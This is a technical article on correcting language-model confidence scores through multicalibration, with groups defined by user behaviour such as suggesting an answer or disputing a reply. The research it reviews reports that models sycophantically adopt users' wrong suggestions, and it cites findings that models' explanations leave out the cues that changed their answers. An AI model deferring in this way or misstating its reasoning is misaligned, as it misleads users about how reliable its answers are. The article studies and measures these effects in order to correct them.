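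Detommaso and colleagues suggest three more practical remedies. The first is to use larger slices. A slice can contain all follow-up turns scoring 0.70 or below, or all those scoring 0.70 or above, instead of only those scoring exactly 0.70. Under mild conditions, a predictor with no gap in any of these larger slices has none in the original ones, so the target stays the same while each estimate uses more data.

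A larger slice contains many different scores, and giving them all the same value would lose information. The second remedy is therefore to fit a curve to the scores within the slice, as in Platt scaling. The paper's term for this is a "linear patch", because the curve is a straight line in log-odds. The patch can make overly extreme scores more moderate while keeping their order.

The third is early stopping. The developer sets aside some labelled interactions as a validation set, and the algorithm stops when a patch no longer improves the Brier score on that set, or when the chosen slice is too small. In the paper's tests, the original algorithm had a worse Brier score than plain histogram binning on all six sets of questions, while the modified one beat histogram binning on five.

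Labels set aside for validation can't be used to fit the correction. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), cross-validation, which rotates the data between fitting and checking, worked well throughout. Rules that monitor a separate validation set did slightly worse. In the same simulations, more groups and finer score levels improved calibration but could slightly increase overall prediction error, especially when they left few examples in each slice. The proof that every patch lowers the Brier score applies only when the patch uses the true accuracy, so it doesn't rule out this increase.

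### A cheaper regression

Patching estimates a separate accuracy for each level within each group. A regression can estimate just one adjustment per group:

new score = f(X) + Σ λ₉ · g(X),

where g(X) is 1 if the interaction belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and λ₉ is the adjustment for that group. The method chooses all the adjustments together to minimise the Brier score. At the minimum, a small change to any one of them makes no difference, which can only be true if the average error within that group is zero. The result is multiaccuracy.

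For the four kinds of interaction above, adding 0.15 for everyone and subtracting 0.20 for S and 0.10 for T gives all four correct scores in a single step, because the effects of the two features add together.

Suppose instead that the two features are especially harmful together, so that accuracy is 0.45 rather than 0.65 when a user suggests an answer on a follow-up turn. The regression now returns 1.00 for neither feature, 0.80 for T only, 0.70 for S only and 0.50 for both. The average score exactly matches the accuracy overall, within S and within T, but all four scores are off by five percentage points. Answers with neither feature score 1.00 even though 5% of them are wrong. Multicalibration rules this out, because all answers with a score of 1.00 would have to be correct. The patching algorithm would find and fix all four errors.

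A logistic version of the regression works in log-odds, which keeps the scores between 0 and 1. In tests by Detommaso and colleagues, its Brier score was almost exactly the same as the improved patching algorithm's. With limited data, one reliable adjustment per group can work as well as many noisy ones, even though the formal guarantee is weaker.

### Gradient boosting and MCGrad

Both methods need someone to list the groups. MCGrad, an algorithm developed mainly at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025, *MCGRAD*). A decision tree sorts cases into sets, called leaves, through a series of tests on their features, and gives each leaf its own adjustment. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

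The algorithm includes the current confidence score among the features. A tree can then split first on whether the user disputed the last reply and next on whether the score is above 0.7. The resulting leaf contains cases from one group within one range of confidence scores, which is the combination multicalibration requires checking.

Adjusting the scores changes which cases fall into that leaf, so MCGrad works in rounds, each fitting a new set of trees using the scores from the round before. Tax and colleagues prove that the remaining multicalibration error is limited by how much one more round would change the predictions, so little error remains once the scores stop changing much. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) extends this result to a wider class of loss functions. In practice, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of eleven test datasets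 when MCGrad stopped after one round, and some datasets needed more than 20 rounds.

MCGrad limits overfitting in two main ways. It stops when another round would increase the loss on a validation set, and if even the first round would, it returns the original scores unchanged. It also sets a minimum for the sum of f(1 − f) over the cases in each leaf, where f is the current score. At the default minimum of 20, a leaf needs 80 cases if their scores are 0.5, but about 2,000 if they are 0.99. Without this minimum, a handful of high-scoring answers that all happened to be correct could push the scores in their leaf to nearly 1.

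The eleven datasets were tables of records about people, used to predict things like income or loan default. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a simple base model by an average of 56%, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups, compared with 1% for the original patching algorithm. On a short list of groups fixed in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and patching by 36%, although MCGrad was not given the list. MCGrad is also much faster with many groups, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000 for patching.

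Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. On one platform, the company ran live comparisons for 27 models that already used Platt scaling, and the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of them. On a second platform, adding MCGrad reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for 86% of the 120 models tested, with a median reduction of 54%.

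Ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of the improvement in the second result, because Tax and colleagues describe the models on that platform as uncalibrated. The deployment figures are also overall measures such as ECE, so they show that the predictions improved but not that they became calibrated within groups. Some models got worse. In a later batch of 65, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. The team investigated a sample of the failures and blamed most of them on mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

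None of these models was a chatbot scoring its own answers, and the team had not tried MCGrad on text. The algorithm handles only yes-or-no outcomes, but whether an answer is correct is a yes-or-no outcome, so in principle the algorithm could take a confidence score and a list of user-behaviour features as input.

### When ordinary recalibration is enough

A simpler method might do just as well. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first large comparison, with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that avoids bins.

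On the tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within groups too. For small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on most datasets, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on one mortgage dataset. It helped badly calibrated models much more, but so did isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that fits a rising step function instead of Platt scaling's smooth curve. For one such model on medical data, patching reduced the worst group's error from 0.287 to 0.104, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.122.

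Multicalibration was more useful for larger models of text and images, where the original patching algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. But isotonic regression sometimes did better. For a language model that detected toxic comments, the worst group's error fell from 0.060 to 0.043 with patching and to 0.032 with isotonic regression. Patching did better for a network that classified Amazon reviews, reducing the error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression.

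However, the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and many settings gave no improvement. They also needed data that could otherwise have helped to train the model, and on the mortgage data, getting the best result for the worst group lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the result for the worst group is good enough.

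Tax and colleagues dispute that isotonic regression is competitive and that multicalibration comes at the expense of accuracy. In their tests, isotonic regression reduced multicalibration error by only 10% on average, or 16% on groups taken from the earlier study, and MCGrad improved predictive performance. Their datasets were larger, with up to 3.2 million records compared with 200,000 in the earlier tabular tests, and their algorithm was better protected against overfitting.

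The two teams also used different measures. The smoothed ECE gives the size of the worst error in probability, whereas Tax and colleagues divided each group's error by the amount that chance alone would produce. With millions of records, even a gap of one percentage point is far larger than chance would produce, so a correction can greatly reduce the second measure without changing any score much. Both teams could be right, because ordinary recalibration may leave errors that are small but clearly not due to chance.

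Later work on other data suggests that good overall accuracy does not guarantee small errors within groups. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often predicted better than a linear model overall but had larger errors within groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested confidence scores for the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on four sets of questions. They started with scores already multicalibrated by topic and added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%.

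The models in the 2024 study were trained on labelled outcomes, often with the features that defined the groups among their inputs, so they could learn differences between the groups. A chatbot's written confidence usually has no comparable link to how often its answers survive a challenge. In Tran's tests, for example, a bare challenge lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy much more than its confidence. Isotonic regression cannot correct a difference like that because its only input is the score.

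### Averages within groups

Multicalibration is a property of averages. In the worked example, about 65 in 100 answers scored 0.65 are correct when a user suggests an answer on a follow-up turn, but we can't tell from the score which ones are correct.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list, and the overlap between two groups is not automatically one of them. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 when an interaction has neither feature or both, and 0.70 when it has exactly one. Average accuracy is then 0.80 for everyone, for S and for T. A constant score of 0.80 is perfectly multicalibrated for these three groups, so the algorithm would make no patches, even though the score is off by 0.10 for every interaction. If "both S and T" were added as a fourth group, the algorithm would detect the error. The first example did not need this group because the early patches happened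 to give the four kinds of interaction different scores.

Fedorova and colleagues found errors of this sort in real data. Among answers about computer security with a topic-multicalibrated score between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't. Average confidence was almost the same in both cases.

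However, Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they carry information about the errors that the existing groups don't capture. In the extreme case, every possible interaction would be its own group, and the confidence score would have to equal the true chance of a correct answer in each one. No calibration set could support this, because it would need labels for every message a user might send.

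A group also can't depend on what happens afterwards. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days had a higher forecast chance of rain than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have picked out those two days in advance. Similarly, a score of 0.8 is too high for any answer that turns out to be wrong, and multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibrated scores for wrong answers as a group.

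## Which features of user input should define the groups?

The developer's choice of groups determines what a multicalibrated confidence score means. If the only group is "everyone", multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration. If every possible interaction is its own group, the score must equal the true chance of a correct answer each time, and Detommaso and colleagues point out that this chance may be 0 or 1. Meeting that requirement would mean knowing which answers are right, which would make a confidence score unnecessary. Useful sets of groups lie between these extremes.

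### What makes a group worth adding

The system must be able to tell which groups an input belongs to when it gives the answer. It can use the message itself, the earlier conversation, the model's reply or facts about the user.

The group must also have a gap between confidence and accuracy that the current score misses. Low accuracy alone isn't enough.

Finally, the group must be common enough for its accuracy to be estimated from the calibration set. Suppose a slice (the interactions in one group that share one score) contains m labelled answers, its true accuracy is u, and its score is off by δ. Replacing the score with the observed accuracy removes a squared error of δ² but adds an average sampling error of u(1 − u)/m. The correction therefore helps, on average, only if

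m > u(1 − u) / δ².

At 80% accuracy, the break-even point is 16 labelled answers for a ten-point error, 64 for a five-point error and 400 for a two-point error. A group with ten confidence levels has ten slices, and each slice needs its own labelled answers, so a rare group is worth adding only if its errors are large.

### Candidate groups

The table applies the tests of detection and error to eight features of user input. How common each feature is depends on the product, and developers can check this in their own logs.

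| Candidate group | How software could detect it | Evidence that the gap between confidence and accuracy differs |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | A yes-or-no question to a model | Strong: in Tran's tests, Qwen2.5-7B's gap changed by +24 points after a wrong suggestion and −31.5 after a right one |
| User disputes the last reply | The same, with the previous turn included | Strong: +13.5 points in the same tests when the user offered no alternative |
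| User sounds certain | A list of phrases, or a model | Indirect: Bhalla and Gligorić found larger shifts in answers, but did not measure calibration |
| Turn number | Counting | Weak: neutral follow-ups barely changed confidence in Harshavardhan's tests |
| Question has a false premise | Only by guessing, since the rule depends on the facts | None so far |
| Unusual spelling or style | A spell-checker or classifier | Weak: Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction, and most scores moved little |
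| Language of the message | A language identifier | No direct evidence |
| Length of the message | Counting | No direct evidence |

Suggested answers and challenges are the strongest candidates. Qwen's calibration gap moved in opposite directions depending on whether a challenge came with the right answer, so "disputes the reply" and "suggests an answer" should be separate groups, and messages that do both should probably form a third. Software can't sort suggestions into right and wrong, but it can check whether the model adopted a suggestion, and accuracy may well differ depending on whether it did. SyRoUP, a method for correcting confidence under user pressure, uses four categories of user.

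Certainty matters mainly when the user has stated an opinion, so a "sounds certain" feature would mostly split the group of suggestions, leaving fewer labels for each part. Turn number is easy to record but may only be a proxy for challenges, which can't occur on the first turn. A developer could include it as a check and drop it if no calibration gap remains once challenges have their own group.

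### When the detector makes mistakes

A detector will miss some challenges and flag some messages that aren't challenges. One option is to define the group as the messages it flags. Multicalibration can then hold exactly for that group, but it only partly protects users who actually disputed an answer.

Suppose 10% of messages dispute the last reply, and the model's next answer is right 50% of the time after these messages and 85% of the time after all others. A single confidence score of 81.5% for everyone is calibrated overall but 31.5 points too high after a dispute. Suppose a detector then flags 80% of the disputes and, wrongly, 5% of the other messages. Accuracy is 62.6% after flagged messages and 84.2% after the rest, so a system that shows those two scores is calibrated for both flagged and unflagged messages. But the average score after a dispute is still 66.9%, about 17 points too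 high.

Ordinary messages wrongly flagged as challenges cause most of the remaining error. These false alarms make up 36% of flagged messages because ordinary messages are nine times as common as challenges. Without the false alarms, the error would be only 7 points.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a limit on how bad this can get. They use a proxy, a classifier that guesses who belongs to the true group. If the proxy is wrong in a share e of all cases, and B is the Brier score of the confidence scores, then

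error in the true group ≤ error in the proxy group + min(e, √(B·e)).

Each error here is the group's average absolute gap multiplied by its share of all cases. The true and proxy groups differ only in the misclassified cases, and no score can be off by more than 1, which gives the term e. The square root gives a tighter limit when B is smaller than e, because the misclassified cases can contribute less error when the scores are accurate.

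In the example, the detector is wrong for 6.5% of messages, so the limit is 0.065. Dividing by the group's 10% share allows a gap of up to 65 points, though the actual gap is 17. The limit is even less useful for rare groups. If only 1% of messages are challenges, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but misses every challenge, so it gives the group no protection. A detector's error rate therefore has to be small compared with the group's share of messages.

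Bharti and colleagues tested the method on predictions of income, public health insurance and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, but not on language models. They hid race, sex or both from the prediction model and trained proxies to guess them from other data. For decision trees, multicalibrating on the proxy groups reduced the guaranteed limit from 0.21 to 0.13 for income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 for X-rays. In the income test, the proxy for white women was wrong for 12.2% of people. Those mistakes probably account for most of the remaining 0.13, so better confidence scores could not have lowered the limit much further.

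False premises are harder to detect reliably, because a model may miss them in the same questions it answers wrongly. Someone might ask why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for work on the photoelectric effect). A model that doesn't know this is likely to answer badly and also to miss the false premise if asked to check for one. Many of the worst answers would then fall in the unflagged group. A different model or a search tool might make a better checker, because its mistakes would overlap less with the answering model's.

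### Clusters and yes-or-no questions

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to language models, and they formed groups in two ways. One was to cluster the prompts by meaning. They used a text encoder to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compressed each embedding to 20 numbers, added the model's confidence score and fitted overlapping clusters, choosing the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion.

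The other way was to have a language model annotate the prompts. It can answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is the following prompt ambiguous?", each of which defines a group. In the experiments, a model generated 23 categories, including algebra, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios, then assigned each prompt to the most likely ones. Such groups are easy to understand and extend, but annotation takes extra time and computation for every answer.

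The researchers tested four open models of up to 13 billion parameters, using a version of P(True) as the starting score. The table gives average Brier scores with the clusters as groups. "Ordinary calibration" is the better of histogram binning and a form of Platt scaling, and picking the better one slightly favours ordinary calibration in the comparison.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Ordinary calibration | Improved patching | Extra gain |
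|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.3242 | 0.2444 | 0.2416 | 0.0028 |
| MMLU | 0.3045 | 0.2281 | 0.2254 | 0.0027 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2608 | 0.2357 | 0.2360 | −0.0003 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4762 | 0.2036 | 0.2016 | 0.0020 |
| MathQA | 0.3767 | 0.1727 | 0.1727 | 0.0000 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2802 | 0.2008 | 0.1974 | 0.0034 |

Ordinary calibration accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On MMLU, it lowered the Brier score by 0.076, and adding the groups lowered it by another 0.003. Even a gain of 0.0034 could come from changing confidence scores by about 6 percentage points, but adding the groups gave no benefit on MathQA or OpenBookQA.

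The models seem to have answered about 22% of the MathQA questions correctly. Giving every answer a score of 0.222 would produce a Brier score of 0.222 × 0.778 = 0.1727, which matches the result in the table. So neither the original scores nor the clusters seem to have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Detommaso and colleagues also used a model's own annotations as groups, then measured calibration within 16 true MMLU topics. The improved patching algorithm had lower error than Platt-style scaling in all 16, but usually only slightly. In law, the typical (root-mean-square) gap was 9.2 points, compared with 9.8 for Platt-style scaling. The difference was larger for security questions, where the gaps were 15 and 19 points. Histogram binning, which uses no groups, did best in four topics.

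The simpler regression, with one adjustment per annotated group, gave almost exactly the same errors as scaling with no groups. The annotated topics apparently added very little information beyond the confidence score. This is a poor result for topic groups on these older models, but it isn't evidence against behaviour groups, because each question was a single message with no suggestion or challenge from a user.

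### Whether to name the groups

Using clusters or embeddings to define the groups would avoid the need to write detection rules. But embeddings mainly represent meaning, so they might barely distinguish "Is it Sydney?" from "It's Sydney, isn't it?".

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a version of this problem. A language model judges which of two answers a person would prefer, and its confidence can be biased by which answer comes first, which is longer and which comes from its own model family. The researchers gave the judge's confidence and an embedding of the difference between the two answers to MCGrad, the boosting algorithm that finds groups by itself. Without any named groups, MCGrad reduced the error related to position by a median of 64%, the error related to length by 60% and the error related to model family by 46%.

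Giving the algorithm groups based on which answer was longer reduced the length-related error by another 32% on average across five datasets, and by nearly half on the largest dataset. Giving it the position groups also helped on every dataset, but giving it the model family made little difference.

The theory in the same work explains why unnamed groups can be partly protected. One part of the limit on a group's remaining error is the share of the judge's error that the embedding fails to capture, multiplied by the share of the group's membership that it fails to capture. This product is small if either factor is small, so an algorithm can correct a group's errors without being able to identify its members, provided that the errors follow some other pattern the embedding captures. Naming the group removes this part of the limit. If the group is not named, the hidden gap in the worst case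 equals the product divided by the group's share of cases, so rare groups can have the largest hidden gaps.

For user behaviour, this favours directly supplying features such as message length, turn number and whether the user disputes the last reply, even alongside an embedding. Counting words or turns takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to rely on an algorithm to learn these features itself.

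### Evidence from programming

The closest evidence on language and length comes from computer code. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) had three open models write ten solutions to each problem in three collections. Automated tests labelled each solution correct or incorrect, and the starting score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They grouped the solutions by programming language, code length and complexity. Users usually choose the programming language, so it resembles a feature of their input, but the length is that of the model's code, not the user's message.

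The results are Brier skill scores, which measure the proportional improvement over always predicting the average accuracy. A perfect system scores 1, the constant prediction scores 0, and anything worse than the constant scores below 0. "Ordinary calibration" again refers to the better of two methods.

| Problems | Model | Ordinary calibration | Original patching | Improved patching | Linear regression on groups |
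|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.383 | 0.232 | 0.480 | 0.463 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | 0.237 | 0.412 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | 0.066 | −0.237 | 0.221 | 0.304 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | 0.069 | −1.856 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.125 | −0.747 | 0.151 | 0.242 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | 0.160 | −0.122 | 0.317 | 0.297 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | 0.097 | −0.038 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
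| McEval | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.112 | −0.039 | 0.479 | 0.447 |

Groups helped in every row with both the improved algorithm and the linear regression, and most of the gains were far larger than in the question-answering tests. The original patching algorithm did worse than ordinary calibration in seven of the eight rows. Campos and colleagues mention its tendency to overfit, but its tolerance may be the bigger cause. They set α to 1/20, which allows a typical gap of up to 32 points in a group containing half of all answers, so the algorithm may have stopped too soon.

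The most impressive result, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably has a simple cause. When this model failed, it had usually produced no usable code. A group for very short code would then consist largely of failures, and the correction would only need to assign low confidence to that group. This is a legitimate use of a group, but a user could see that usable code was missing without a confidence score.

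In a separate comparison that left out solutions with no code, the groups still made Qwen3-Coder's confidence scores on LiveCodeBench more informative, raising the skill score from 0.278 with histogram binning to 0.416 with improved patching. But overall expected calibration error (ECE) got slightly worse, rising from 0.050 to 0.069.

Campos and colleagues also tried different sets of groups on McEval, which covers 40 programming languages. Language helped most when used alone, and complexity helped least, partly because it overlaps with length. Using language, complexity and length together worked best.

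The benefit varied between languages. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, the typical gap was 75 points before correction, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after improved patching. For Lua, it was about 18 points after either method, so Lua gained nothing from having its own group. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, and the researchers tested on only some of them, so the figures for single languages are rough.

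Human languages may not behave the same way, but the result suggests checking each one separately, because a correction that works well in one language can leave a large error in another.

### Groups to protect and groups that add information

A developer may want to include a group even if doing so doesn't improve overall accuracy. Fedorova and colleagues call a group externally important if there is an outside reason to require calibration within it. Their example is medical questions, where a misleading score could lead someone to follow bad advice. Groups based on the language of the message could also qualify, since a company may want its scores to be equally reliable for French and English speakers.

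Other groups are useful only because they reveal errors. Fedorova and colleagues call these groups internally important. A new group qualifies if, at some point during patching, a patch to it is more valuable than a patch to any existing group, or if its calibration error still exceeds the tolerance after the algorithm has corrected the existing groups. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the same patches as before, so the Brier score can't improve.

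In the computer-security answers, for example, opposite errors cancelled out within a topic. The model answered correctly 17 times out of 34 when its reasoning included several plausible answers, and 48 times out of 53 when it didn't. These counts are small, but a difference of 40 points is too large to explain by chance alone.

A group must reveal new errors, but that is not enough, and an extra group can even make the scores worse. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common kinds of interaction, A, B and C, have accuracies of 1, 0 and 0.6 and starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group is "A or B", the algorithm corrects A to 1 and B to 0 but leaves C at 0.2, which gives a Brier score of 0.133.

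Adding the group "everyone" gives the algorithm a more valuable first patch, which raises A and C from their shared score of 0.2 to their joint accuracy of 0.8. But B also has a score of 0.8, so the algorithm can no longer distinguish A from B. Because the example's tolerance is very loose, the algorithm stops there, with a Brier score of 0.32. The starting scores are perverse, since the answers that are always wrong score highest, but the example shows why a developer should test each new group on data that the algorithm hasn't used.

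In their main experiment with Qwen3-8B, Fedorova and colleagues used ten reasoning groups. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning and answered one yes-or-no question for each group, such as whether the reasoning included an independent check of a step. It saw neither the correct answer nor the confidence score. The topic groups were clusters made with the same text encoder that Detommaso and colleagues had used. These are the Brier scores on held-out questions:

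| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Everyone (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

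Topic groups improved on ordinary calibration by 0.010 to 0.034 here, several times the gains in the 2024 tests. How much topics help evidently depends on the model and the questions, so a group that was useless for one model may help another. Adding the reasoning groups did not systematically harm calibration within topics. The average error across topics was slightly higher on two sets of questions, slightly lower on one and unchanged on the fourth.

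The quality of the annotations mattered. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, adding its groups to the topics still improved the Brier score on all four sets, but the gain on MMLU was only 0.003, compared with 0.015 with Gemma's groups.

Simple text rules did better than the small model on three of the four sets. The rules used the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". On the three sets other than PopQA, they achieved about 60% of Gemma's gain without extra model calls. Similar rules might work for user messages, where phrases like "are you sure" or "that's wrong" are common signs of a challenge.

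### Could the model's reasoning replace behaviour groups?

If pressure from a user makes a model hesitate or change its answer, its written reasoning may show this. Multicalibrating across groups based on that reasoning might then correct the errors that groups based on user behaviour were meant to catch. Nobody appears to have tested this. In the experiments by Fedorova and colleagues, each question was a single message, and no user suggested an answer or objected to one.

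Their results for topics offer a partial comparison. Correcting for reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even without using topic labels. On MMLU, it reduced the error in the worst topic from 0.061 with ordinary calibration to 0.029, which made topic groups (0.031) nearly redundant. Topic groups were still useful on PopQA, where they reduced the error from 0.436 to 0.090, compared with 0.192 when correcting for reasoning.

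Errors caused by user pressure may be harder to detect from a model's reasoning than topic-related errors. Fedorova and colleagues cite experiments in which misleading cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention those cues in their explanations. A model could adopt a user's wrong suggestion and argue for it confidently. Its reasoning would then show none of the hesitation that the ten questions are meant to detect, but the user's message would still contain the suggestion.

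Behaviour groups are also worth keeping for practical reasons. A developer who uses another company's model may not have access to its full reasoning, but always has the user's message. If calibration for people who dispute an answer is itself a goal, their group belongs on the list even if it adds nothing to overall accuracy.

To test whether the behaviour groups are redundant, a researcher could collect labelled conversations that include suggestions and challenges, correct the scores using the reasoning groups alone, and then measure the gap between confidence and accuracy within each behaviour group on new data. Any gap too large to be chance would be an error that the reasoning groups had missed.

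## Has anyone corrected confidence by user behaviour, and did it work?

Two research teams have corrected models' confidence scores based on user behaviour, and both improved the scores in simulated conversations. SyRoUP fits a separate correction curve for each of four behaviours, defined by whether the user suggests an answer and how certain they claim to be. MTCal corrects confidence at each turn while a user keeps objecting. Neither method handles overlapping behaviours, and no one appears to have published a test of full multicalibration across user-behaviour groups.

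### A separate curve for each kind of suggestion

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated users who suggest an answer when they ask a question. Some add "I am about 20% sure I am correct", some claim 80%, and some don't say how sure they are. The researchers asked the model each question twice, once suggesting the right answer and once suggesting a random wrong one. They could then set the share of right suggestions by discarding some of the results.

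The experiments used 3,900 exam and reasoning questions, plus 800 unfinished conversations whose outcome the model had to forecast, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. The open models tested followed suggestions closely. On the forecasting task, Llama 3.1 8B was right 62% of the time without a suggestion, 17% after a wrong one and 93% after a right one.

Ordinary Platt scaling has one slope and one intercept for everybody. SyRoUP adjusts both for each behaviour k:

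new score = σ((α + aₖ)z + β + bₖ),

where z is the logarithm of the raw score. The four behaviours are no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated certainty, one with low certainty and one with high certainty. The adjustment bₖ raises or lowers all the scores for a behaviour, while aₖ changes how much the raw score counts. If a model's answer probability means little once the user has suggested an answer, for example, a smaller slope moves those scores closer together.

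The table shows question-answering results, with the probability of the answer's tokens as the raw score. The last two columns are Brier skill scores, the share of the variation in correctness that the confidence scores explain. Accuracy is averaged over the three models tested.

| Suggestions that were right | Accuracy without a suggestion | Accuracy with one | Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
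| 0% | 57% | 43% | 6.47% | 7.34% |
| 25% | 57% | 54% | 4.74% | 4.85% |
| 75% | 57% | 74% | 2.62% | 7.32% |
| 100% | 57% | 84% | 2.00% | 13.14% |

SyRoUP helps most when suggestions change accuracy most. When a quarter of the suggestions are right, the model is about as accurate with a suggestion as without one, so fitting separate curves corrects little. Each group's average accuracy alone would explain about 0.1% of the variation in that row, 3% in the next and 9% in the last. This accounts for most of SyRoUP's gain in all three rows.

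The rise from 2.62% to 7.32% lowers the Brier score by about 0.01, equivalent to moving a typical score by 10 percentage points. This reduction is about three times the largest gain from topic clusters in the first multicalibration tests on language models, although the models and questions were different.

A shared curve can also harm people who suggest nothing. When every suggestion was right, Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.259 on the answers without a suggestion. Giving all of those answers a confidence of 50% would have done better, at 0.25. The accuracy of the answers with a suggestion had presumably pulled the curve too high.

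These results cover only two of SyRoUP's four behaviours, because the question-answering comparison left out users who stated their certainty. The researchers also refitted both methods for each share of correct suggestions, so the table doesn't show how well a correction fitted to one population of users would work on another.

### When users say how sure they are

The forecasting experiments included all four behaviours in equal numbers. In one version, the users' stated certainty was reliable, so those who claimed to be 20% sure were right 20% of the time. In the other, users were right half the time whatever they claimed. These are the Brier skill scores:

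| Raw score | Reliable users: Platt scaling | Reliable users: SyRoUP | Unreliable users: Platt scaling | Unreliable users: SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.99% | 2.23% | 0.94% | 0.06% |
| Answer probability | −0.55% | 5.01% | −0.14% | 0.19% |
| Answer probability, when the prompt also asks for confidence | −0.18% | 1.35% | −0.35% | −0.70% |

SyRoUP did better on all three scores when users were reliable, though even its best result explains only 5% of the variation. With unreliable users, it improved one score slightly and worsened the other two. These differences are no larger than those between random splits of the data, so they may be noise.

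SyRoUP had little useful information in the unreliable case, where half the suggestions are right. The models' average accuracy there is about 53% with a suggestion and 56% without one. If stated certainty doesn't predict who is right, the extra slopes and intercepts mostly fit noise.

A user's claimed certainty has little effect on the model by itself. On question answering, accuracy after a wrong suggestion was only 2 to 3 points lower when the user claimed to be 80% sure than when they claimed to be 20% sure. The claim is useful mainly as a clue to whether the suggestion is right, so SyRoUP's gain with reliable users depends on how closely their claimed certainty matches how often they are right.

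Sicilia and colleagues also found that Brier scores were usually lower when users made suggestions, and took this as a sign that confidence estimates are robust to suggestions. Their appendix gives a less reassuring explanation. If a model follows its users and they are nearly always right, its accuracy is high and easy to predict. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, produces a Brier score of 0.13 at 84% accuracy and 0.24 at 57%. So the lower Brier score doesn't mean that the confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

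### How close SyRoUP is to multicalibration

Every interaction belongs to exactly one of SyRoUP's four behaviours, so fitting its formula is the same as running Platt scaling separately for each behaviour. Each fitted intercept makes the average score for that behaviour equal its average accuracy in the calibration set, which is multiaccuracy over four groups that don't overlap.

SyRoUP isn't multicalibration, because if its correction curve has the wrong shape, the corrected confidence can be too high at some levels and too low at others. Sicilia and colleagues report Brier scores but not the gap between confidence and accuracy for each behaviour, so it isn't clear how well SyRoUP calibrated each group on new data.

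Separate curves also become impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features, such as "disputes the last reply" or "writes in French", have 1,024 combinations, and each would need its own slope and intercept. A simple extension would give every feature one adjustment and add up the adjustments that apply. With overlapping features, this is essentially the logistic regression used for multiaccuracy, except that the slopes can also be adjusted.

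Whether the model adopted the suggestion would be a useful feature to add. The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of its value, because a correct answer matches a right suggestion and differs from a wrong one. When 75% of suggestions are right, the averages for the three models imply that matching answers are correct at least 82% of the time and differing answers at most 48%. SyRoUP uses the same curve for both kinds of answer, so only the raw score can separate them.

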